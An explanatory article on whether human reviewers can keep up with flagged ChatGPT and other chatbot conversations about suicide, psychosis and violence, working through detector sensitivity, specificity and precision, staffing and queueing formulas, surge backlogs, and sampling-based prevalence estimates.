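# Can human review keep up with millions of intimate AI conversations?

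## What is reviewed, by whom and for what purpose

In human review, people working for the company behind an AI chatbot read some of its conversations with users and decide whether anyone should act. They cannot read everything, so software first scans the conversations and flags some of them, along with some accounts, for them to review. Many of the conversations that matter most here are intimate, with users writing about wanting to die, an illness, a love affair, or someone they would like to hurt.

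ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, has the largest audience. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported more than 1 billion weekly users at the end of August, and in September the company announced 1.2 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* traces the method behind these figures to a 2025 study that counted log-ins and browser cookies, so a person who had two accounts, or who visited from two devices without logging in, could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses this method.

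It is harder to establish how many of these users are in trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) provides the estimates below, and the last column applies them to an audience of 1 billion.

| Sign sought | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
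| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

The rates are more than a year old, so the last column gives only an order of magnitude. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed, and that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the result considerably. The rows don't add up to a total because one person can show several signs. In the top row, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

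Each share is an estimate of prevalence, the proportion of users, conversations or messages that truly have the feature sought. For psychosis and mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. If the affected users write about as much as everyone else, roughly one in seven of their messages shows signs of either condition, and if they write more, the fraction is smaller. A reviewer who opened one of their messages at random would probably see nothing wrong. The sensible unit of review is therefore the case, meaning one user's conversation or set of conversations, judged as a whole.

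### How a conversation reaches a reviewer

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's review procedure, chiefly for violence. The first step is automated detection. The tools include classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models that work through a text before giving a verdict, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. Cases can also come from reports by users and outsiders, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*.

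Trained staff then assess the flagged conversation or account. They look at the exchange that triggered the flag, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They may find that the user has broken the rules or might commit violence. They may instead dismiss the case, give it a low priority or escalate it for deeper investigation. Only a limited subset of cases reaches that stage, where staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

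If review finds a serious breach of the rules, OpenAI closes the account, looks for the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones; the user can appeal. When a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), however, OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because people's exchanges with ChatGPT are so private.

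For self-harm, the outside person is a parent or a friend. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert about suicide, self-harm or violence and, since August 2026, about eating disorders. Since May 2026, adults have been able to name one contact in advance. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this contact. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a "small team of specially trained people" then reads the conversation, and aims to do so in under an hour. If the team shares the concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and no transcript. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* promises that the conversation will not go to human reviewers unless the user has received the warning. An adult who has named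 nobody gets the chatbot's own reply, which may include a crisis line or advice to call the emergency services.

Little is public about the reviewers themselves. OpenAI described the team that handles threats to others as "small" in 2025 and the trusted-contact team as "small" in 2026, without giving a number either time. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation and 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026. It does not give the number of conversations that staff read or of cases that OpenAI took to the police. OpenAI has disclosed somewhat more about quality control. In its European transparency report for 2024, it said that it typically relies on manual review for violations that can lead to a user losing an account, that internal experts regularly check the reviewers' work, and that human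 raters periodically check the output of the automated systems.

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, has published a similar outline that focuses on the software. Its detectors are versions of Claude, each prompted or specially trained to spot one type of violation, and several can run at once during the user's conversation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also describes hash-matching for images of child abuse, reports from users and action against whole accounts. The outline does not give the number of people who check what the detectors find.

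European law may make more information about review public. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online services, requires companies to report on their use of automated tools and on their human moderators. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the class of services subject to the law's strictest rules. The law firm Slaughter and May gives January 2027 as the compliance deadline.

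### Four jobs under one name

Whether human review can keep up depends on its purpose, because companies use it for at least four tasks that require vastly different amounts of reading.

Reaching a person in danger is the most demanding purpose of review. Reviewers have to read every case that looks acute, at any hour, soon enough for a parent, a friend or the police to act. Even a correct verdict may be useless if it arrives two days late. The workload also grows in proportion to the number of users.

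The work of enforcing the rules also grows with the number of users, but it can wait longer and more of it is automated. In 2024 an automated system at OpenAI tracked each account's violations, sent warnings and could close accounts after repeated misuse. Some of the reading returns to people when users appeal. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals, about one for every twenty bans. These bans cover every kind of violation, and most may have had nothing to do with intimate conversations.

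One reviewer often does both of these jobs on the same case, and the answers can differ. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a user in Canada for possible violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it for breaking the rules. They also considered referring it to the police but decided against it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that, according to Canadian police allegations, the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge eight months later. Ann O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that, from what the company could see at the time, there was no credible and imminent planning that met its threshold for referral. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, which no longer required a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an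 attack. It would have referred the account under the new criteria.

The review therefore worked as enforcement. The software caught the account, a person read the case, and OpenAI banned the account. But the judgement of danger failed, and more reviewers applying the same threshold would presumably have reached the same result. The ban also closed the account in which OpenAI could watch this user, and O'Leary acknowledged that the company discovered a second one only after the user's name had become public. None of this shows that a call to the police would have prevented the killings.

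Reviewers also measure how often harm occurs by reading a sample of conversations and estimating a rate, as in the prevalence table above. This work is not urgent. The number of conversations they need depends on how rare the harm is and how precise the estimate must be, and a service with a billion users needs hardly more than one with a hundred million. The sample must include conversations that no software flagged, because reviewers who read only flagged ones can learn how often the detector raises false alarms but not what it misses.

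The last job is to check how the model behaves, so reviewers judge the chatbot's replies. They can do this with test conversations before a model is released, without reading any real user's conversations. For its 2025 update, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists assess more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic. They agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. These specialists were grading difficult examples, chosen because models tend to fail on them, so the agreement rate is weak evidence about routine cases. Still, it suggests that a larger staff may not produce uniform verdicts.

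A company can therefore get better at measurement and testing without growing, even as its audience doubles. But its capacity to reach people in danger has to grow with its audience, unless its software becomes more selective without missing more of those people.

### Why a confidence is harder to judge than a post

Reviewers on a social network typically judge posts, which are short, finished statements shown to other people. Methods built around posts are poorly suited to chatbot conversations, most obviously because of their length. The sentence that triggered the flag may sit among hundreds of others, and the reviewer has to decide how many of them to read. The chatbot's behavior can also change during the conversation. In 2025 OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long exchanges, so that ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many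 messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. A reviewer who read only the start of such a conversation would miss the later failure.

A message can also mean something different in light of earlier conversations. A user might describe despair on Monday and ask a routine question about medicines in a new conversation on Thursday. Either conversation alone is inconclusive. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how a separate model gives ChatGPT this context by writing short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. The company keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them when a serious concern arises. In more than 4,000 internal evaluations, the notes scored on average 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying, because a chatbot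 that relies on a wrong note may misread an innocent question. Human reviewers need the same context, but getting it takes time and intrudes further on the user's privacy. To understand Thursday's question they must read Monday's conversation, and perhaps much that is unrelated to either.

Reviewers must also judge what people mean. Novelists plan murders with ChatGPT, students ask about massacres for their coursework, and many people joke about death when they are tired. OpenAI says its systems must tell real planning apart from other talk of violence, including fictional, historical, political and personal discussion. A reviewer has only the text, without the tone of voice or years of acquaintance that would help a friend, and cannot ask the user a question. Reviewers can mistake a story or joke for a real plan, and they can also miss a real plan that someone presents as a story.

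Finally, a threat on a social network may have thousands of readers, any of whom can report it, so the company doesn't have to rely on its software alone to detect it. ChatGPT also has a way to report content, but in a private conversation the only person who can use it is usually the one who wrote the words in question, so a case the software misses may go unnoticed.

### Four measures of a detector

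The quality of any such system depends on four numbers. Suppose a detector scans 1,000 conversations, of which 100 are true cases. These counts are invented, and true cases are far rarer in real traffic.

| | True cases | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- **Prevalence** is the share of conversations that are true cases: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
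- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the detector catches: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves alone: 855 of 900, or 95%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that turn out to be true cases: 90 of 135, or 67%.

The same measures apply to a human reviewer, who also misses some true cases and raises some false alarms. Sensitivity matters most to the person in danger, while precision determines how much time reviewers spend on harmless conversations. Precision falls steeply as true cases become rarer, even if the detector gets no worse. If a company sets its detector to flag on weaker evidence, some of the ten missed cases move into the flagged row, but so do more harmless conversations. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

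## How many reviewers would it take?

A detector's error rates determine how many cases reach reviewers, and a short formula then gives the number of reviewers needed:

$$\text{reviewers} = \frac{\text{flagged cases per week} \times \text{handling time}}{\text{productive hours per reviewer per week}}$$

*Flagged cases per week* is the number of users whose conversations the software passes to a person, counting each user once a week even if several messages triggered a flag. *Handling time* is how long one reviewer spends on a case, including reading the context and recording the decision. *Productive hours* are the hours a reviewer can spend on cases each week, after subtracting breaks, training, meetings and an allowance for holidays and sickness. If 9,000 cases arrive each week, each takes 10 minutes (a sixth of an hour) and each reviewer has 30 productive hours, the company needs 9,000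 × 1/6 ÷ 30 = 50 reviewers.

Companies have some control over these terms. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from a professional association for online safety workers, explains that a platform can change how many cases come in by raising or lowering its threshold for review. Handling time depends partly on instructions, such as how far back in a user's history to read, and partly on software that highlights the relevant passages. Reviewing fewer cases or spending less time on each means that more are missed or misjudged.

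### Reading everything

OpenAI's latest published message count appears to date from August 2025. According to Maginative's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users*, the company said users were sending more than 3 billion messages a day. Khaberni's *ChatGPT يتلقى 3 مليارات رسالة يومياً* (2026), citing the New York Post, gives the same figure a year later.

The number of messages per day is probably higher by now. When OpenAI gave the figure, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent an average of roughly four messages a day each. At that rate, today's 1.2 billion users would send about 5 billion a day. People also write more as they get used to the service. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) breaks messages down by country and type of use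 but gives no total.

Even the old figure of three billion messages a day is too many for people to review. It amounts to 21 billion a week, or about 35,000 every second. At 10 seconds each, reading them would take 58 million hours a week and 1.9 million reviewers. At one second each, which is too short to take in most sentences, it would still take 194,000 reviewers. Moderators do judge some social media posts in seconds, but a reviewer would also need to see the chatbot's replies, which this count leaves out.

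Reviewers would spend nearly all of this effort on messages that need no action. OpenAI estimates that one message in 2,000 contains signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A reviewer who spent 10 seconds on each message would find one every five and a half hours, or about one per working day.

### Reading only what the software flags

The next calculation is illustrative. It uses two figures OpenAI has published, 1 billion weekly users and the 0.15% of them who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These 1.5 million users count as the true cases. The other inputs are assumptions, including a detector sensitivity of 90%, 10 minutes per case and 30 productive hours a week per reviewer. The two columns differ only in specificity.

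| Per week | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 1,350,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Harmless users flagged | 9,985,000 | 998,500 |
| All flags | 11.3 million | 2.3 million |
| Precision | 12% | 57% |
| Reviewers needed | 63,000 | 13,000 |

In both columns the detector misses 150,000 true cases, and no number of reviewers will find them among the flags.

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the precision directly. The share of users who are both true cases and flagged can be written in two ways. It is the prevalence multiplied by the sensitivity, and it is also the share of all users who are flagged multiplied by the precision. Setting the two equal and dividing by the flagged share gives:

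$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{prevalence} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{prevalence} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\text{prevalence}) \times (1-\text{specificity})}$$

The denominator includes everyone the detector flagged, both the true cases it caught and the harmless users it flagged by mistake. The true cases caught are 0.0015 × 0.9 = 0.00135 of all users. With a specificity of 99%, the mistaken flags are 0.9985 × 0.01 = 0.009985, which brings the total to 0.011335. The share of flagged users who are true cases is therefore 0.00135 ÷ 0.011335 = 0.119, or about 12%.

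Before the detector runs, there are about 666 harmless users for every true case. At 99% specificity, it flags 90% of true cases and 1% of harmless users, so a true case is 90 times as likely to be flagged. Among flagged users, the ratio falls to 666 ÷ 90, or about 7.4 harmless users for every true case. At 99.9% specificity, it falls to 0.74. Specificity has to exceed about 99.86% for most flags to be correct at this prevalence and sensitivity.

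OpenAI has made the same point with a medical comparison, noting that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Among a million people, a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would catch 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flag 9,999 who are healthy, so only about 1% of the people it flagged would be ill.

The figure of 13,000 reviewers in the right-hand column depends on a better detector, because specificity rises while sensitivity stays at 90%. If the company instead made its existing detector stricter and sensitivity dropped to 60%, it would need 2,500 fewer reviewers but miss another 450,000 people a week.

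An error in the prevalence has only a small effect on the number of reviewers needed for the weaker detector, because false alarms make up most of their work. If the true share of users were 0.30%, the number of reviewers at 99% specificity would rise by only 12%, to about 70,000. At 99.9% it would rise by more than half, to about 20,500.

The number of reviewers also depends on whether specificity is measured per user or per message. The table measures it per user over a whole week, but a detector may score messages one at a time. With 3 billion messages a day and 1 billion users, the average user sends 21 a week. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and its errors are independent, about 2% of harmless users will get at least one false flag during the week. A specificity of 99.9% per message is then only about 98% per user, and the company needs about 123,000 reviewers.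 To reach 99.9% per user, the detector would need about 99.995% per message. Real errors probably cluster, since a crime novelist may set off the detector all week, so the gap should be smaller. Still, a published specificity would be hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to users or messages.

### Who is eligible and how long a case takes

Ten minutes per case is a guess. A reviewer might dismiss an obvious joke in one minute, while a long conversation that follows several earlier ones could easily take thirty. The number of reviewers needed rises in direct proportion to the average time per case.

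The number of accounts that can lead to a notification matters even more. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI said it limits alerts to parents with linked accounts, and among adults only those who have named a trusted contact are covered. OpenAI hasn't published the share of users in either group. The last two columns below assume that 1% of accounts can lead to a notification, and that true cases and false alarms are as common among them as among all other accounts.

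| Handling time | All users, 99% specificity | All users, 99.9% | 1% eligible, 99% | 1% eligible, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6,300 | 1,300 | 63 | 13 |
| 10 minutes | 63,000 | 13,000 | 630 | 130 |
| 30 minutes | 189,000 | 39,000 | 1,900 | 390 |

A large company could plausibly employ 130 or even 630 reviewers. But the work has become manageable because the company no longer reviews the cases of most people in danger. Of the 1.5 million true cases, 15,000 belong to eligible accounts, and the detector catches 13,500 of those. Josh Golin, who runs the child-safety group Fairplay, told Engadget that most parents do not use such tools, partly because companies make them hard to find. If OpenAI persuaded more families to link their accounts, its review workload would grow.

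OpenAI has called its review teams "small". If that means 50 people, the formula implies they could read 9,000 cases a week at 10 minutes each, fewer than 1% of the 1.35 million true cases that the detector in the illustration flags. A team of that size could keep up only if few accounts were eligible, the software passed on very few cases, or reviewers read each case quickly.

### Why average capacity is not enough

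The calculation so far uses weekly totals, but parents need warnings in less than a week. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before a parent is notified, and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt. Jonas told CNN that OpenAI has the staff to do this.

OpenAI's hour starts with the user's prompt, so it has to cover detection, waiting, reading and sending the alert. TSPA's *time to action* also starts when the user creates the content, while its *response time* runs from the report to the decision. TSPA notes that cases usually spend most of their response time waiting in a queue. Moderation teams therefore often track the percentage of cases that exceed a target as well as the average. OpenAI has given its target but not the percentage of cases that exceed it.

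Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how long a case is likely to wait. It starts with the *arrival rate*, the number of cases that come in per hour. Multiplying this by the handling time in hours gives the workload $a$, the average number of busy reviewers. If $c$ reviewers are on duty, their *utilisation* is $a/c$. With 600 arrivals an hour and 10 minutes per case, $a$ is 100, so a team of 110 has a utilisation of 91%.

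The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang worked out the chance of having to wait for telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. The result, now called the Erlang C formula, gives the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy:

$$C = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}$$

The average wait is then $C$ multiplied by the handling time and divided by $c-a$, the number of spare reviewers. As the workload approaches the number of reviewers on duty, the wait grows without limit. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution (most are short and a few are very long), and that every case stays in the queue until a reviewer reads it.

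Under these assumptions, a large team keeps waits short. With 110 reviewers and 600 cases an hour, 24% of cases have to wait, and the average wait over all cases is 14 seconds. These figures change if the reviewers can't share the work, for instance because they read different languages.

| 110 reviewers, 600 cases an hour | Share of cases that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One team of 110 | 24% | 14 seconds |
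| Ten separate teams of 11 | 68% | 7 minutes |
| 110 reviewers with separate queues | 91% | 100 minutes |

Utilisation is 91% in every row, and the staffing formula gives the same answer for all three. In a single large team, someone is nearly always about to finish a case, but a reviewer with a private queue who gets three long cases in a row has no one to pass the fourth to.

### A three-hour surge

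Erlang's formula doesn't cover sudden changes in the arrival rate, which are probably the greater danger for a large team. A widely reported suicide or a faulty update to the detector might cause one. Suppose arrivals rise from 600 to 900 an hour for three hours and then return to normal. The 110 reviewers each clear six cases an hour, or 660 in total.

During the surge the backlog grows by 240 cases an hour, so it reaches 720 after three hours. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, a case arriving then waits 720 ÷ 660 hours, or about 65 minutes, before anyone opens it. When arrivals fall back to 600 an hour, the team can reduce the backlog by only 60 cases an hour, so clearing it takes 12 hours.

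If reading takes 10 minutes, a case that waits more than 50 minutes misses the one-hour limit. About 2,300 cases would miss it, and about 1,700 of those would arrive after the surge had ended. Yet the surge adds only 900 cases to a normal week of 100,800, less than 1%, and a manager who looked at weekly totals would see a team with spare capacity.

The company could prevent the backlog by calling in 40 more trained reviewers for the three hours, if that many were available at short notice. Without them, the existing team could keep up by cutting its handling time from 10 minutes to 7 minutes 20 seconds, with some loss of accuracy, or the company could raise the threshold and leave more than a quarter of the incoming cases unread. It could also use triage, so that reviewers read the most urgent cases first and the rest wait longer. Triage protects the people in most danger only if the cases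 are sorted correctly before a reviewer reads them.

### Nights, languages, breaks and second opinions

Keeping 110 reviewers on duty around the clock requires a staff of 616. A week has 168 hours and each reviewer works 30 productive hours, so each seat takes 168 ÷ 30 = 5.6 reviewers. The staffing formula would give 560 for the same 100,800 weekly cases, because it assumes that every productive hour goes to a case. The other 56 reviewers provide the spare capacity that keeps waits short.

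TSPA recommends spreading a team across time zones to extend its hours. That works well for English or Spanish, which people speak in many parts of the world, but is harder for languages whose speakers mostly live in one region. According to OpenAI, more than half of active users mainly used a language other than English by June 2026. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic led, while Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had grown fastest in relative terms among languages with at least 1 million active users.

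Small languages are expensive to cover. A language with 1 million weekly users, 1% of them eligible, would produce about 113 flags a week at a specificity of 99%. Reading them would take 19 hours, which is less than one person's weekly work. But keeping one reader of that language on duty at all times would take 5.6 reviewers, who would spend almost nine-tenths of their productive hours waiting. Fifty such languages would take 280 reviewers, even if hardly any cases arrived.

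Machine translation would let one team share all the cases, but it could also lose the hints that reviewers need to judge them. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for families, told Engadget that teenagers in the United States talk about distress differently from those in the Netherlands or Singapore. Torney thinks OpenAI would probably need a substantially global workforce to respond well within an hour.

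Breaks reduce productive hours, and 30 may be too many for people who read about suicide all day. With 25 productive hours, every estimate rises by a fifth, so 13,000 reviewers become about 15,700. Breaks also have to be staggered so that several reviewers aren't away at once.

Second opinions can add far more work. One option is to have two people read every case independently and a third settle disagreements. If the first two differed on a quarter of cases, roughly the rate among OpenAI's mental health specialists on their difficult examples, each case would need 2.25 readings on average, and 630 reviewers would become about 1,400. Getting a second opinion only when the first reviewer wants to escalate takes less work. If first readings are accurate, this adds about 12% to the work at 99% specificity and 57% at 99.9%. It reduces false alarms to parents but doesn't protect someone whose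 case the first reviewer wrongly dismissed.

### Which numbers are public

OpenAI has published its number of users, its estimates of prevalence, a count of messages from 2025 and its one-hour aim, but even these figures need careful reading. Double counting is possible, and CTV News reported that the 1 billion users OpenAI announced in July 2026 covered all its AI products, including the programming tool Codex, which presumably fewer people confide in. The prevalence estimates come from OpenAI's own detection, so detection errors may affect them too.

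The remaining inputs are guesses: sensitivity, specificity, handling time, productive hours, the share of accounts eligible for a notification and the way flags rise and fall over a day. The calculations for languages and second opinions add more assumptions. In the table of handling times alone, the answer ranges from 13 reviewers to 189,000, so the illustration can neither confirm nor refute Jonas's assurance that OpenAI has enough staff. Golin asked how many chats the company flags and reviews each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each on average. With those figures, outsiders could check whether the team is large enough for the average workload. To judge the one-hour aim, they would also need to know how many cases arrive each hour in each language and what share staff finish on time.

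## What a random sample can and cannot reveal

Suppose a company picks 0.1% of its users at random each week and has reviewers read their conversations. With 1 billion users and the 0.15% rate of suicidal planning or intent that OpenAI estimated in 2025, the sample contains 1 million users, about 1,500 of them true cases. If the reviewers judge every case correctly, the company can estimate the overall rate at between about 0.142% and 0.158%. But the sample misses roughly 1,498,500 other users who are also at risk. Someone in crisis every week for a year would have about a 5% chance of appearing in at least one of the 52 samples.

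Random sampling can therefore estimate a rate well, but it is nearly useless for reaching a particular person. The precision of the estimate depends on how many people are in the sample, while a person's chance of being reached equals the share of all users whose conversations reviewers read.

### How precise a sample can be

Any sample has some sampling error, the difference due to chance between its rate and the rate in all the conversations. Statisticians usually express it as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

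The simplest case is a sample with no harm in it at all. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding nothing among $n$ users is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers find no harm in a random sample of 10,000 users, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence, or 300,000 people among a billion. This limit comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the sample size. The 3 is used because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

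*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs four of the paper's six authors. Clinicians read 600 random conversations without seeing the software's verdicts. Six contained signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. Zero failures in 600 gives an upper limit of 0.5% of conversations. But only 1% of the conversations involved any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that Ash failed in half of those. Similarly, based on the six alone, the 95% interval for how often Ash offers crisis resources when there is risk runs from 54% to 100%.

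When reviewers do find cases, they can calculate a 95% confidence interval using the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. Suppose they find 5 true cases among 10,000 users. The interval for the expected count runs from about 1.6, where 5 or more cases would turn up only 2.5% of the time, to about 11.7, where 5 or fewer would be equally unlikely. For a billion users, the best estimate is 500,000 people, but anything from about 160,000 to 1.2 million is compatible with the sample.

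A company can also work backwards from the precision it wants. If $h$ is the acceptable margin on either side of the rate, the number of independent cases it needs is:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

For a rate of 0.15% and a margin of a tenth of that, or 0.015 percentage points, $n$ is about 256,000. That sample would contain about 384 true cases. Estimating the rate of any rare harm to within a tenth takes roughly the same number of cases, so a harm ten times rarer requires a sample ten times larger. Halving the margin quadruples the number of readings.

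Reviewing 256,000 cases would be expensive but feasible. At 10 minutes per case and 30 productive hours a week, it would take 27 reviewers a year.

### Why messages from one person count for less

These formulas assume that observations are independent, but messages from the same user are related. Someone who writes about suicide in one message is much more likely than a stranger to do so in the next. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 messages, 100 from each of 100 users, and find nothing. They have observed only 100 people, so the upper limit on the share of users in danger is about 3%. That is a hundred times higher than if the messages had come from 10,000 different people.

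The usual adjustment divides the number of messages by a *design effect*, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of messages per user and $\rho$ is the correlation between messages from the same user. With 21 messages per user and a made-up correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 7, so a sample of 256,000 messages would be about as informative as 37,000 independent ones.

Sampling messages also favours heavy users, because someone who writes 200 messages a week is ten times as likely to be picked as someone who writes 20. To estimate a share of users, the company should sample users and read each one's conversations as a single case. If it has already sampled messages, it can calculate the interval with a bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples from the original one and records how much the estimate varies. The computer has to draw whole users, with all their messages.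 *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method for pairs of reviews of scientific papers, resampling whole papers 10,000 times.

Copied text can create the same problem between users. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of abusive behaviour towards chatbots, found repeated texts in the sample it used to measure the precision of its flags. The repeated texts made the interval for overall precision too narrow.

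### When mistakes outnumber true cases

The calculations so far also assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose they catch 90% of true cases and wrongly mark 1% of harmless ones, the same error rates as the weaker detector in the staffing table. They would then mark 1.1335% of users, more than seven times the true rate of 0.15%. A larger sample would narrow the interval around this inflated estimate without correcting it.

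Almost all of this error comes from false alarms. Reviewers who raised none but missed 10% of true cases would report 0.135%, which is close to the true rate. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures violations of its rules. They calculate that if the true rate is 0.1%, wrongly marking 0.1% of harmless items makes about half of all positives false. In the study of abuse towards chatbots, software put the rate of hateful messages at 0.010%, but only 1.3% of the flags in that category were correct.

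In 1978 Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published a correction that works backwards from the reported rate to the true one:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the example, this gives (0.011335 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89 = 0.0015, or 0.15%, which is the correct rate. But the company has to know very accurately how often its reviewers err. If it believed their specificity was 99.1% instead of 99%, it would calculate a rate of 0.26%. If it believed 98.9%, it would get 0.04%, and at 98.8% the answer would be negative.

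Analysts often replace a negative prevalence estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does. In the simulations of *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), this made estimates too high on average when true cases were rare and specificity was low. Even with a prevalence of 1% and a specificity of 99%, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true prevalence only 90% to 91% of the time.

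A medical example shows how much uncertainty the correction can add. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) applied the correction to HIV tests of 225 pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve women, or 5.3%, tested positive, and the corrected estimate of prevalence was 2.4%. Its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with a prevalence anywhere from zero to almost 10%. Most of this uncertainty came from estimating the test's specificity on only 32 people without HIV.

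Even if the reviewers' error rates were known exactly, the number of false alarms would vary by chance from sample to sample, and that variation would make the few true cases harder to count. By the variance formula that Edwards and colleagues give, estimating the 0.15% rate to within a tenth of its value would take about 2.4 million readings by these imperfect reviewers, compared with 256,000 by perfect ones.

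The error rates must also come from cases like those in the sample. Researchers often test a labeller on a set with extra positives, since a random set would contain too few. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), software agreed with a human annotator on 92.4% of labels for risky chatbot replies, but the paper warns that this figure comes from targeted sampling and does not describe accuracy in the whole population. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the quality of a machine judge as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On the same biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. A company that measured its reviewers' errors in English and applied the correction to Arabic could likewise get a wrong estimate.

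The correction cannot be calculated when a check never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automated check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. The check had zero sensitivity and 100% specificity, which makes the formula's denominator zero. The reported rate therefore contains no information about the true rate.

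### Reading more of the likely cases

Most of the conversations reviewers read in a simple random sample come from people who are plainly not in danger. In *stratified sampling*, the company divides users into groups, takes a random sample from each and weights each group's rate by its share of all users. The company can use the detector's flags to define the groups.

The weaker detector in the staffing table flags 1.1% of the audience. About 12% of flagged users are true cases, compared with 0.015% of unflagged users. If reviewers make no mistakes, reviewing random samples of about 10,000 flagged and 33,000 unflagged users estimates the overall rate as precisely as reviewing 256,000 users chosen at random without regard to flags. To combine the two samples, the company must know each group's share of the audience.

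Reviewers can also use the unflagged sample to estimate how many people the detector misses. They would expect to find about five true cases among the 33,000 users. If they found five, the Poisson interval would imply that the detector could be missing between about 49,000 and 350,000 people a week, for a sensitivity between 79% and 97%. To estimate the number of missed people to within 10%, reviewers would have to check about 2.5 million unflagged users.

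Mistakes are especially damaging in this group, where reviewers who wrongly mark 1% of harmless cases would produce about 330 false positives alongside the five true ones. If a second reviewer reread every positive, and both reviewers had the error rates above and erred independently, about three false positives would remain, along with four of the five true cases. But an ambiguous conversation is likely to mislead both reviewers, so the number of false positives would probably be higher.

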